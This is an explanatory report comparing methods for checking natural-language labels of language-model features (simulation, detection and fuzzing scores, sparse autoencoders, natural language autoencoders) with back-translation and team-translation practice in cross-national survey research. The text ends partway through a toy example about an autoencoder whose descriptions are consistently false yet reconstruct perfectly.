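# Checking natural-language labels of model features with methods from survey translation

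## Feature labels, translated questionnaires and what equivalence means

A feature label is a short description in ordinary language, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s", of what one internal part of a language model responds to. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, use these labels to navigate models with hundreds of thousands of parts or more. That is too many to label by hand, so another language model usually writes the labels. They tend to read well but may not accurately describe the parts they are attached to, and the field has no settled way of checking.

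Survey researchers have worked for decades on a similar problem. A survey that compares countries needs its questionnaire in several languages, and the comparison is invalid if the Polish version measures something different from the English one. Researchers have therefore developed procedures for producing translations, reviewing them and testing them on respondents. Several of these procedures have close counterparts in checking feature labels, but others rely on assumptions about the source text that do not hold for a neural network.

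### Activations, neurons and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers recompute in turn. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a neuron as one intermediate dimension of a layer's feed-forward network, the part of the layer that processes each token on its own. A neuron activates on an input when its value for that input is positive.

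Many neurons are hard to label because they do more than one job. A neuron that activates on inputs with nothing visible in common is called "polysemantic". The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents a vast number of concepts by spreading each over a combination of neurons. Any single neuron then takes part in many concepts, so a one-line label for it is likely to be vague or partial.

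A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a separate network with one hidden layer, and its training task is to rebuild the model's activations from a few active units at a time. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, write the arrangement as follows. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a list $z$, usually a much longer one, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat h = b + Dz$. Training minimises

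$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\,\Omega(z)\right]$$

where the left-hand term measures the error in the rebuilt activation, $\Omega(z)$ penalises a list with many active entries, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Each entry of $z$ is a feature.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9b that have 16,000 or 131,000 features, of which a few dozen are active on a typical token. In their tests, labels for SAE features scored well above labels for neurons, which fits the idea that an SAE separates some of the concepts that neurons mix. But training rewards an SAE for accurate reconstruction using few active features at a time, and not for features that a person could put into words, so some features may have no good label.

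### Where the labelling pipeline came from

Using one model to label the parts of another became popular in May 2023. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI project, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of the older and much smaller GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activation on a single token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description as the label. Using only this description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on excerpts it had not seen. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

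Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in three hundred, had labels that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said at the time that the vast majority of labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than people did. The team offered several explanations. A neuron's behaviour may be too complex for a short description, or the neuron may track a concept that people have no word for. The labels also described only the texts that activated a neuron, not the neuron's effect on the model's output. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao, a member of the team, with noticing that the labels were too broad and with discovering a "don't stop" neuron. Examples derived from that neuron still serve as a test case.

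Since then researchers have replaced nearly every component but kept the overall procedure. They label SAE features where Bills and colleagues labelled neurons. Open models such as Meta's Llama can write and score the labels, and yes-or-no tests that need less compute have replaced much of the token-by-token prediction. Most of these changes appear together in the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, which began as a 2024 project of the research group EleutherAI. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still gives its scorer almost exactly the same instructions as that pipeline for one of the tests. Newer methods change how the label is produced. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates it from the feature's own representation, but still uses a model to check reference labels against marked snippets of text, with instructions to be wary of vague wording such as "things" or "important words".

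### One feature, from texts to label

Paulo and colleagues discuss a feature that responds to the word "buffer", and it shows well how much can turn on a small choice.

The pipeline first ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model, in chunks of 256, and recorded where each feature was active. A feature that never activates in the sample cannot get a label. With the 131,000-feature SAE, this happened to 15 percent of features in an average layer. With a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1 percent.

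The explainer, the model that writes the label, was Llama 3.1 70b Instruct. For each feature, it received 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens between markers and their activation strengths listed underneath. It was instructed to write a short description of what the snippets had in common.

The label depended on which 40 snippets the explainer was given. From the texts with the strongest activations, it produced a label about buffers, things that separate or protect other things in physical, chemical or digital settings. From a sample across the whole range of activation strengths, it produced a wider label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, of the television series. The wider label scored 0.95 and 0.93 on two tests, against 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one. Apparently the feature tracks a run of letters at least as much as an idea, and the strongest examples did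 not show this.

A wide sample does not always produce a better label. A second feature responds to mentions of food and leftovers. The label written from its strongest texts was sensible and scored 0.89 on both tests. The label written from the wide sample was a confused description of prepositions, possession and quantity, and scored barely above chance. Wide samples give better labels on average, and Paulo and colleagues recommend them, but someone who wants to know about a particular feature still needs to test its label.

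### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The model that does the testing is the scorer. It sees the label and some texts, never the feature itself.

Simulation is the original test of Bills and colleagues. The scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token. Write $a_t$ for the true activation on token $t$, $s_t$ for the predicted one, and a bar for the average over all tokens. The score is the Pearson correlation

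$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

which reaches 1 when predictions and activations rise and fall in exact proportion and lies near 0 when they are unrelated. Done token by token, simulation costs around 30 times as much as the newer tests. It also favours broad labels, because researchers usually draw the test texts from a feature's strongest activations, plus a few at random.

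Detection asks less of the scorer. Here the label works as a classifier, and the scorer only has to pick out the texts on which the feature is active. The score is usually the balanced accuracy, the average of two hit rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating texts identified}}{\text{all activating texts}}+\frac{\text{non-activating texts rejected}}{\text{all non-activating texts}}\right)$$

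The averaging matters when the two groups differ in size. EleutherAI tested each label on 50 activating and 20 non-activating texts. A scorer that marked every text as activating would be right on 50 of 70, or 71 percent, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, which is chance.

The scorer's instructions in Paulo and colleagues include a sample item with the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position" and five texts. The table shows the correct answers alongside those that two sensible readers might give, one taking the label to mean tight ends only and the other taking it to mean football positions in general.

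| Text mentions | Feature active? | Tight ends only | Any position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tight end of the Patriots | yes | yes | yes |
| Months in *The Lord of the Rings* | no | no | no |
| A defensive end at a media day | no | no | yes |
| Videos that cannot carry ads | no | no | no |
| A tackle and a guard | yes | no | yes |

The narrow reader finds one of the two activating texts and rejects all three others, for a balanced accuracy of (1/2 + 3/3)/2 = 0.75. The broad reader finds both activating texts and rejects two of the three others, for a balanced accuracy of (2/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Each reader gets four of the five answers right, and neither gets all five because the correct answers include a tackle but not a defensive end. So the same label can get different scores depending on how the scorer interprets "specifically".

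Detection can give a perfect score to a label that is too broad. In EleutherAI's hypothetical example, a feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", so the label "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. With invented numbers, a test might have 30 activating texts with "don't stop", 20 with "won't stop", and 20 random texts that happen not to contain "stop". The narrow label identifies 30 of the 50 activating texts and rejects all 20 random ones, which averages to 0.80. The broad label identifies all 50 and rejects all 20, for a score of 1.0. Only texts with "stop" in other contexts could expose its error, and random sampling seldom supplies them. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence for a label as weak if it comes only from selected activating texts, and as moderate if the label correctly predicts activation on unseen texts, both activating and non-activating.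 The stronger grade requires hard counterexamples and a label that separates the feature from similar ones.

In fuzzing, the scorer sees texts with some tokens between markers and judges whether those tokens, rather than the whole text, fit the label. In EleutherAI's version, the markers were around active tokens in 50 texts and around randomly chosen inactive tokens in 20. Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing scores correlated more closely with simulation scores (rank correlation 0.75) than detection scores did (0.44).

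The tests can disagree about the same label. One feature activates on "is" in sentences like "This is needed because", and its label describes verbs that link a subject to further information. That label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" plainly fits it, but 0.43 on detection, because linking verbs appear in nearly all texts and so the label does not help tell texts apart. A label for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to identify which part of the address the feature responded to. Paulo and colleagues therefore advise using more than one test. They also report that labels assigned at random score about 0.51, while the typical label scores around 0.75, halfway between chance and a perfect score. In EleutherAI's early trials, the scorer did well on correctly marked texts but failed badly on wrongly marked ones.

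### Why surveys translate for equivalence

In survey research, an instrument is a device for measuring attitudes or circumstances, such as a questionnaire. Translation is the most common way to produce equivalent instruments in different languages, according to Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg's *Questionnaires in Translation*. Behr, Braun and Dorer (2016), in *Measurement Instruments in Cross-National Surveys*, treat equivalence as the precondition for any meaningful comparison between countries. In one of their examples, an international survey item on civil disobedience found less support in the United States and Canada than in Germany and Spain. Follow-up questions showed that the North Americans more often associated the phrase with violence, so to that extent people had answered different questions. But trust in politicians was also lower in Germany and Spain, so the raw figures mixed a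 difference in interpretation with a real difference in trust.

A literal translation does not guarantee equivalence and sometimes prevents it. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in the online handbook Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, discuss the item "Employees often pretend they are sick in order to stay at home." The nearest single word for "employees" in one country's language covered only office staff, so the translators wrote the equivalent of "employees and workers". American questionnaires ask whether people have trouble walking several blocks, and Behr and colleagues suggest using a distance in metres for German respondents. Both versions change the wording to keep the stimulus, the thing the respondent reacts to. Mohler and colleagues expect a translation to preserve a question's meaning, format, stimulus and measurement properties, such as the range of possible answers.

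Behr and colleagues use a scheme with increasingly strict levels of equivalence. Construct equivalence means that both versions of a questionnaire measure the same underlying thing. Measurement unit equivalence also requires a step on the scale to be the same size in both. Scalar equivalence adds a common zero point, without which a researcher cannot interpret a difference between two countries' averages.

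Harkness, Dorer and Mohler (2016), in *Assessment*, another chapter of the Guidelines, separate two questions about whether a translation has succeeded. The first is whether the text is a good translation, which includes whether it captures the content of the source and gets the tone and response scale right. The second is how the translated question performs once people answer it. A question needs a good text to perform well, but a good text does not ensure that it will. Mohler and colleagues report that one European version of an item about herbal remedies used the technical word for phytotherapy. An independent assessor passed it as correct, though most respondents probably would not have understood it. Harkness and colleagues therefore hold that the evidence has to include statistics on the answers as well as a reading of the text. These statistics include tests of measurement invariance,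 which check whether an item relates to the thing measured in the same way in every group.

The plausibility of a feature label should likewise be judged separately from its faithfulness, meaning how true it is to the model's actual behaviour. Feldhus and Kopf observe that explanations written by language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful. Figures from Lee and colleagues also suggest that labels can be rated highly by careful readers and still predict rather little. Five of the researchers rated labels that GPT-4 had written for relatively interpretable neurons, with the neurons' activations in front of them, and the average rating was between 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5. In simulation, labels for the same class of neurons scored about 0.22. The two scales are not directly comparable, and the simulator was a weaker model than GPT-4, which probably lowered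 the simulation scores.

### How far the comparison goes

No published study appears to have applied a full survey-translation protocol to feature labels. The analogy below between translating questionnaires and labeling features is this report's own.

| Survey translation | Feature labelling | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Source item | Feature | The original, whose meaning has to come through |
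| Translation | Label | The new wording that stands in for it |
| Translator | Explainer | Studies the original and writes the new wording |
| Back-translator | Simulator | Works from the new wording alone, back towards the original |
| Respondents | Texts | Supply the data on which the two versions can be compared |

On this reading, the feature's activation on a text is the answer to the source version, and the activation the simulator predicts from the label and the same text is the answer to the translated version. If the two agree over many texts, the label performs well as an instrument. The grades of equivalence help specify what a score leaves out. Doubling every prediction or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change a Pearson correlation, so even a perfect simulation score is no evidence that the predictions and activations share a unit or zero point. Detection and fuzzing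 scores don't measure the strength of activation. All of these scores are evidence at most about construct equivalence, which is whether the label and the feature pick out the same thing.

The back-translator is the weakest match in the table. Back translation means putting a translated text back into its original language and comparing the result with the original, a check that the Guidelines no longer recommend. A person has to judge whether the two wordings match, whereas simulation produces two columns of numbers that can be compared without that judgment.

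Two deeper differences are that features have no author and no native speakers. Survey translators who cannot resolve an ambiguity are supposed to ask the project's coordinator, and the designers can annotate the source questionnaire to explain what a term is meant to cover. A feature comes out of an optimisation, so nobody can say what it was intended to mean. The team procedure now standard in survey translation also depends on reviewers who know both languages well enough to notice when a phrase is off. Someone reviewing a feature label can only look at more texts and numbers, the same kinds of evidence the explainer used.

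A feature label also has to summarise far more than a translation does. A questionnaire item and its translation are each a sentence or two long. A feature is a function that assigns a number to every token of every possible text, and a label describes it in perhaps twenty words, so even the best label nearly always leaves something out. Survey translators face a comparable problem when the target language has no matching concept. Mohler and colleagues tell them to find the closest approximation and to record clearly that full equivalence is lacking. A feature label normally comes with a score but no note of what it omits.

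Interpretability researchers can test a label far more thoroughly than survey researchers can test a translation. Respondents are expensive, they tire, and they cannot answer the same question twice as if for the first time. Behr and colleagues write that large pretests in every participating country almost never happen. Even the European Social Survey, a leader in translation methods, usually runs its quantitative pretest in only two countries. Harkness and colleagues add that small pretest samples can rule out some of the most useful statistical methods. Tests of a feature have none of these limits. Researchers can run it on ten million tokens or on sentences written to find where the label fails, and they can give every text to both versions. They can also force the feature on and read what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes Gemma produce words related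 to reputation, though the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern. A label written from those texts would have missed this effect on the model's output, which is the most useful fact about the feature.

With so much data available, a bad label ought to be easy to catch, provided the check suits the fault. The main faults are these:

- Unstable: a different explainer, prompt or scorer gives the same feature a different label or score.
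- Over-broad: the label also covers texts on which the feature is inactive.
- Shared: one label fits several features that respond to different things.
- Incomplete: the label leaves out part of what activates the feature.
- Limited to some inputs: the label holds in one language, script or type of text and fails in another.
- Causally wrong: the label may predict when the feature activates, but it misdescribes what the feature does to the model's output.

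## What back translation caught and missed in the European Quality of Life Survey

Back translation is the best-known check on a translated questionnaire. It lets a survey coordinator who reads no Latvian look for mistakes in the Latvian questionnaire by comparing the English original with an English version made from the Latvian. But the coordinator can judge the Latvian text only through this second translation, which may have mistakes of its own.

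### The 1970 procedure and its limits

The psychologist Richard Brislin did not invent back translation, but he made it famous. Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, had 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam translate or back-translate six short essays. Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, a thesis that argues against the method, goes through the experiments closely. Brislin ended up recommending seven steps:

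1. Write the English so that it is easy to translate, with simple sentences and no metaphors.
2. Find competent translators who know the subject.
3. Have one bilingual translate the text and another put it back into English without seeing the original.
4. Have several raters compare the versions and mark "meaning errors", the differences that would lead readers to understand the texts differently. If they find any, repeat step 3, and change the original English where that helps.
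5. Once the raters find no more errors, try the translation on speakers of the target language and have a bilingual examine it critically.
6. Give the questionnaire to bilinguals, some in English, some in translation and some in a mixture of the two, and compare their answers.
7. Report how well the different checks agreed.

Later users often kept only the middle steps of this procedure. *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations* (Behr and Hanke, 2019) describes the basic form as a translation, a back translation, a comparison and corrections. Brislin himself no longer discussed step 6 in his 1986 textbook chapter. Coulthard counts four different sequences of steps in the 1970 paper alone, so readers can't tell from a citation of that paper what a study's translators did.

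Brislin could change the English as well as the translation, an approach he called "decentering". He applied it to a 33-item questionnaire on people's tendency to present themselves favourably, which his students translated into Chamorro, a language of Guam. The work took three rounds, six translators and more than 200 hours, and removed around 50 errors in meaning. In the final test, 80 bilinguals answered in English, in Chamorro or in a mixture, and the four groups' average scores were all between 13.95 and 14.45. This is a good result, but each group had only 20 people and scores typically varied by about five points, so the test could easily have missed a two-point difference between the languages.

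Brislin also explained how a poor translation could produce a back translation that closely matches the original. Translators may habitually pair words that are not really equivalent, such as the Spanish "amigo" and the English "friend". A capable back-translator may work out what a bad translation was trying to convey. The translation may also keep the grammar of the English, which makes it easy to turn back into English but useless for respondents who know only the target language. Pretesting on Guam found errors that back translation had missed, and Brislin agreed with an earlier researcher that nobody should depend on the technique alone. Dept remarks in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* that people who cite Brislin for the method often forget that he also described its shortcomings.

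Some of the figures in Coulthard's account support this. Two raters, one of them Brislin, compared 90 back translations with their originals. They largely agreed on which texts had many errors, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.93. They agreed much less on what the errors were. Depending on the essay, the rater with the shorter list had marked only 51 to 64 percent of the errors on the longer one. Other raters, who were bilingual, compared the original English directly with the translations. Their error counts correlated at 0.58 with the counts from the back translations, so either count accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. One set of Palauan translations had the fewest errors but was back-translated into very poor English, so anyone who read only the English would have blamed the first translator for the back translator's errors.

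### The survey and its records

Eurofound, the European Union's agency for living and working conditions, runs the European Quality of Life Survey. Researchers usually date its third round to 2012, but interviews in the 27 member states began in autumn 2011, and only those in seven other countries took place in 2012. The member states alone needed 31 versions of the questionnaire in 25 languages, according to the *3rd European Quality of Life Survey Translation report* by GfK EU3C, which coordinated the fieldwork.

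Back translation was one of several steps. Two local translators independently translated each new or modified question, and a project manager at the national survey agency reviewed the results. An outside agency, TranslateMedia, then translated the final version back into English. It could not see the English master, the separate drafts or the translators' comments, which were in hidden columns of the spreadsheet. GfK EU3C compared the returned English with the master and raised any problems with the local managers. Finally, a native speaker who had not worked on the translation checked it.

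The procedure had a large gap because TranslateMedia received questions from the 2003 and 2007 surveys, about half the total, only if somebody had modified them. Keeping the old wording made sense, since changes would have interfered with comparisons over time, but it meant that an old mistake could stay in the questionnaire without ever going through this check. It also gave the survey much less freedom than Brislin had to change awkward English.

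The spreadsheets had a column for each stage and, together with the logbooks, recorded what the back-translators had written and how the coordinators assessed it. Dorothée Behr, a survey methodologist at the German research institute GESIS, used these records for two comparisons, reported in *Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017). For the first, Behr had additional people repeat the coordinators' task of comparing the back translations with the English originals. They did not consistently detect the same presumed flaws. Everyone was reading the same pairs of English texts, so the result of a back translation evidently depends on who reads it, much as it did on Guam.

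Behr then compared the back translation results with checks by native speakers, who looked at the translations themselves. Back translation had uncovered some real problems, but it had also produced "quite a number of false alarms" and missed many of the problems that the native speakers found. Behr considers the missed problems the more serious failing. That seems right, because a false alarm mostly wastes the team's time, while a missed problem reaches respondents. The native speakers were also making judgments, and another group might have listed somewhat different problems, but they could at least see the wording that respondents would see.

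### Three questions and what happened to them

Behr and Hanke give an example of each outcome:

| English original | Back translation | Fault in the translation? | Visible in the English? |
|---|---|---|---|
| charities (e.g. fundraising, campaigning) | "election campaigning" | yes | yes |
| I have felt downhearted and depressed | "I've felt low and depressed" | yes | no |
| a club, society or an association | "an association, a collective or a federation" | no | apparently |

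Back translation caught an error in the item on social movements and charities. The German translator had translated "campaigning" as "Wahlkampf", which refers only to election campaigns. A respondent who collected signatures for a human rights group might well have decided that the item did not apply. The back-translator translated "Wahlkampf" correctly, so a reader with no German could see that the back translation mentioned elections and the original did not. The error was visible because the German word was narrower than the English one and English has an ordinary phrase for the narrower meaning.

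The German translation of "downhearted and depressed" wrongly used "depressiv", which is probably too strong. "Depressiv" suggests the illness or a lasting disposition, while "deprimiert" or "niedergeschlagen" would suit someone who has had a bad fortnight. English uses "depressed" for all of these, so the natural back translation of "depressiv" matched the original and hid the change in meaning. The back-translator made no mistake, and a more literal back translation would have looked just as good. Forms of address cause the same problem. German has a familiar "du" and a polite "Sie", but both come back as "you", so back translation would not catch a questionnaire that inappropriately addressed pensioners as "du".

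Brislin's capable back-translator hides errors in another way, by repairing them. If a translated question has a garbled clause, a professional who guesses what it was meant to say will tend to write a clear English sentence, because that is a translator's job. Instructions can help. For a later experiment, Behr and Hanke planned to ask back-translators for a "documentary translation" that made no improvements. Such an instruction would not have revealed the problem with "depressiv", however.

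Literal back translations have a drawback too, because they can make a sound translation look wrong. The original item about clubs asked about taking part in the social activities of a club, society or association "not related to your work". The back translation referred to a collective and a federation, "without any connection to the professional activity". This reads like a different and rather bureaucratic question, but the translation was sound. Languages divide up voluntary groups in different ways, so the translator has to find words that cover roughly the same range, and the back-translator has to choose an English word for each. Even when both choose reasonably, the result can differ greatly from the original. *Measuring patient-reported outcomes* (2011) notes that the back translation of a good translation "may well look nothing like the source questionnaire." A coordinator who treated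 the difference as an error might ask for wording closer to the English and end up with a worse question.

### Experiments with rival methods

Behr's comparison shows which problems back translation missed in one survey, but not whether another method would have produced a better questionnaire or whether respondents would have answered differently. A few experiments have addressed these questions.

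Behr and Michael Braun, also at GESIS, compared a simple back-translation procedure with team translation, in which translators and survey specialists discuss the drafts in the target language. They started from initial German translations of International Social Survey Programme questions, which had 29 issues, such as mistranslations and awkward wording. None of these issues remained in the team's final version, while 22 remained after back translation.

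They then tested both sets of wording in a web survey of 972 respondents in Germany, and Behr (2022) published the data in *Back translation vs. team translation approach*. For each of 15 questions, respondents saw one of the two translations at random. The answers differed significantly on five questions, and only one of these differences clearly came from an error that back translation had left in place. With around 490 people per version, the survey would often have missed differences smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation. Still, most of the remaining errors had no large effect on the results.

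Follow-up questions in the same survey help explain why. One item asked whether pollution or extreme weather had affected the respondent's neighbourhood. When the German text used "Nachbarschaft", 8 percent of people said they had thought of their neighbours, but nobody did when it used "Wohngegend" (the area where one lives). The wording changed what some people had in mind, but the average answers were about the same.

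It is harder to say how much of the gap between 0 and 22 is due to the method. Behr and Hanke planned to take the team versions from existing translations at GESIS, which specialises in this work. They pointed out that a given result may be due to the people involved rather than the method. They also expected the two methods to do equally well when experienced survey translators work on simple questions.

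Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural adaption of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*, tested back translation and expert committee review separately. They made four French versions of an English questionnaire, using back translation, a committee, both or neither, and randomly assigned them to 4,074 people with rheumatoid arthritis, chronic kidney failure or diabetes. Fifteen bilingual people compared the versions with the original and ranked those made with a committee best (p = 0.0026). The translation errors involved style, intensity, time frame, breadth and meaning. Epstein and colleagues concluded that back translation has a "moderate impact", whereas a committee helps to ensure accurate content.

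The patients' answers barely differed between the four French versions. Epstein and colleagues used the comparative fit index, which normally runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a statistical model matches the data. When they required the model to be identical for all four French versions, the index fell by no more than 0.01, a drop small enough to treat the versions as equivalent. French and English answers fitted a model with the same scale steps, but requiring the same starting points as well lowered the index by at least 0.022. The French versions therefore had what Behr and colleagues call measurement unit equivalence with the English original, but not scalar equivalence, so comparing French and English averages directly would have been unsafe. The cause might be an error shared by all four translations, or a difference in how French and English speakers answer such questions. The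 close agreement among the French versions did not reveal this problem.

In Sweden, two groups independently translated a 30-item questionnaire on quality of life with rheumatoid arthritis. One group used back translation. The other used a "dual-panel" method, in which bilinguals translate the text together and a panel of lay people then reviews the wording. Only seven items were identical, so even short questions leave translators much room for choice. In *Effects of Method of Translation of Patient-Reported Health Outcome Questionnaires*, Hagell, Hedin and colleagues (2010) had 23 bilingual Swedes, 50 patients and two lay panels totalling 11 people judge the other 23 items. According to the evidence summarized in *The Holm and Cordoba Urinary Tract Infection Score*, a paper on a German dual-panel translation, lay people prefer the dual-panel wording, but there are no obvious differences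 in the questionnaires' statistical performance.

In all three experiments, the choice of method affected how the questionnaire read more than it affected the statistics. One explanation is that well-designed questions still work when the translation is a little clumsy, in which case many of the errors that back translation misses do little harm. But the neighbourhood item suggests that averages can also stay the same when people are answering slightly different questions, and averages that match in one sample may not match in another.

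### Why health researchers keep it

Health researchers have mostly kept back translation, and their best argument for it is that they combine it with other steps. *Cross-cultural adaptation of health-related quality of life measures* (1993), a set of guidelines for adapting patient questionnaires, recommends it for making versions equivalent in meaning, idiom, experience and concept. By the time of Epstein and colleagues' experiment, standard recommendations also included an expert committee. *Synkinesis assessment in facial palsy*, which describes the Dutch version of a patient questionnaire, says back translation seems to be the most accepted method but that no evidence supports this preference. It also cites a 2008 review by Acquadro and colleagues, who found no evidence for any one method and strongly advised researchers to combine several steps.

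This position is reasonable, because a check that finds only some errors is still worth having if other checks look for the rest. The designer of a questionnaire seldom reads all the languages it is translated into, and a back translation gives them something to ask about. If the word "election" appears in the back translation of a question on charities, the designer can settle the matter with one email to the translator. The European survey combined back translation with two initial translations and a check by a native speaker.

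The argument depends on the other steps taking place. Ozolins, Hale and colleagues report in *Translation and back-translation methodology in health research* that medical researchers often adopt back translation uncritically and fail to document how they did it. A clean back translation may then replace the review that should have accompanied it. In *Back translation as a documentation tool*, Son (2018) proposes using back translation to document a translation for people who cannot read it, and leaving quality control to other methods.

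### When a round trip is informative

The coordinator wants to know whether the translation $T(s)$ means the same as the source question $s$, but can only compare $s$ with the back translation $B(T(s))$. How much this comparison reveals about the translation depends on the back-translation step $B$.

For back translation to reveal an error, the back-translator must not know the original question, and hiding its spreadsheet column may not be enough if the question is famous. The back-translator must also reproduce faults instead of fixing them. Finally, the original language must have different words for the meanings at stake. If a right translation and a wrong one both come back as "depressed", the coordinator cannot tell them apart by comparing them with the original. This last condition varies from question to question, and a coordinator who does not know the target language will have difficulty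 telling where it fails.

The result also depends on who compares the texts. A reader has to know what the question is for to see that "election campaigning" is a serious change and "federation" probably a harmless one. Hawkins, Cheng and colleagues (2020) complain in *Translation method is validity evidence for construct equivalence* that translation methods rarely include a description of what each item is intended to cover. It would also be sensible to have more than one reader, since readers agreed poorly both on Guam and in Behr's study.

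Even when these conditions hold fairly well, a warning deserves more weight than a clean result. Suppose that 20 of 100 translated questions have a real fault, and that back translation catches a quarter of them, roughly the share of issues it removed in Behr and Braun's experiment. Suppose it also raises a false alarm on 10 of the 80 sound questions. The coordinator then has 15 warnings, of which 5 are real, so finding each real fault takes three queries to the translator, which is reasonable. But 15 of the 85 questions without a warning are also faulty. That is about 18 percent, compared with 20 percent before back translation. The false-alarm rate and the number of faulty questions are invented, but with a catch rate this low, a clean result is always weak evidence that a question is sound.

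Back translation also misses some differences even when it reproduces the original exactly. A Dutch psychologist adapting an American test of general knowledge can translate "Who is the president of the United States?" word for word, and the back translation will match the original. The question is still easier for Americans than for the Dutch, and researchers need answers from both countries to find that out.

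## Natural language autoencoders: turning an activation into text and back

In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an interpretability method that works much like back translation. The method, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses a pair of language models. The verbalizer turns an activation of the model under study into a few short paragraphs of English, and the reconstructor turns the English back into an activation. Anthropic counts the text as good if the activation that comes back is close to the original. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains that the method turns the text back into an activation because researchers don't know what an activation encodes and so cannot check a description of it directly. A survey coordinator who can't read Latvian orders a back translation for much the same reason.

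An NLA explanation may cover dozens of features at once, because it describes everything the model represents at one layer while processing one token. A feature label describes a single feature across all the texts that activate it.

### How the two halves learn

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build a verbalizer and a reconstructor from copies of the model they want to explain. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with the activation $h$ inserted at a placeholder, where the numbers for an ordinary word would go. It writes four or five snippets of text, totaling fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one $h$ came from. It receives the text inside a second fixed prompt, and a simple learned transformation turns its last activation into an estimate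 of $h$.

Plain copies of the model work badly as a verbalizer and reconstructor. A verbalizer that has not been trained on activations writes nonsense when given one in place of a word, so the team gave both parts a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation on the last token and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to that point. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a later critique, puts the number of texts at about 500,000.

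The prompt for these summaries asked Claude for the features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. One text, about the arrest of Korean officials in 1519, breaks off partway through a title, "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's summary begins by noting that the dynasty's name needs completing. The verbalizer was therefore first trained on one model's guesses about what another model might be representing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases into the text.

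After the warm start the two halves train together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h-AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $AV$ is the verbalizer, $z$ the text it writes and $AR$ the reconstructor. All activations have length 1. The reconstructor's share of this is ordinary regression, with the text as input and the true activation as the right answer. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because it picks separate words and there is no smooth way to adjust a word so as to shrink the error. In the NLAs for open models, it writes several texts for each activation, each text earns a reward of $-\lVert h-AR(z)\rVert^2$, and training makes the better-rewarded texts more likely.

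The reward does not depend on whether a person could read the text, so the team added a penalty. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes this penalty as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from their values after the warm start. Training weighs the penalty against the reward, so the verbalizer has to stay fairly close to the style of Claude's summaries. Some early runs without the warm start drifted into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving, so reconstruction evidently does not need readable English.

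Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success against a reconstructor that ignores the text and always returns the average activation, $\bar h$. Its error is the variance of the activations, $V=\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2$. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is the share of this error that the NLA removes:

$$\text{FVE}=\frac{V-\mathcal{L}}{V}$$

The score is 0 for returning the average every time and 1 for returning every activation exactly. At 0.7, the squared error is 30 percent of the error from always returning the average. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, an outside project, measured 0.71 for Anthropic's public NLAs on texts not used in training. Raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 for Google's Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100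 chips.

### Four false descriptions with a perfect score

Suppose a model has only four possible activations, each a point on a circle of radius 1. The verbalizer describes every one wrongly, but always in the same way.

| Text the model read | Activation | Verbalizer's description | Trained partner returns | Outside reader returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | (1, 0) | "a court judgment" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
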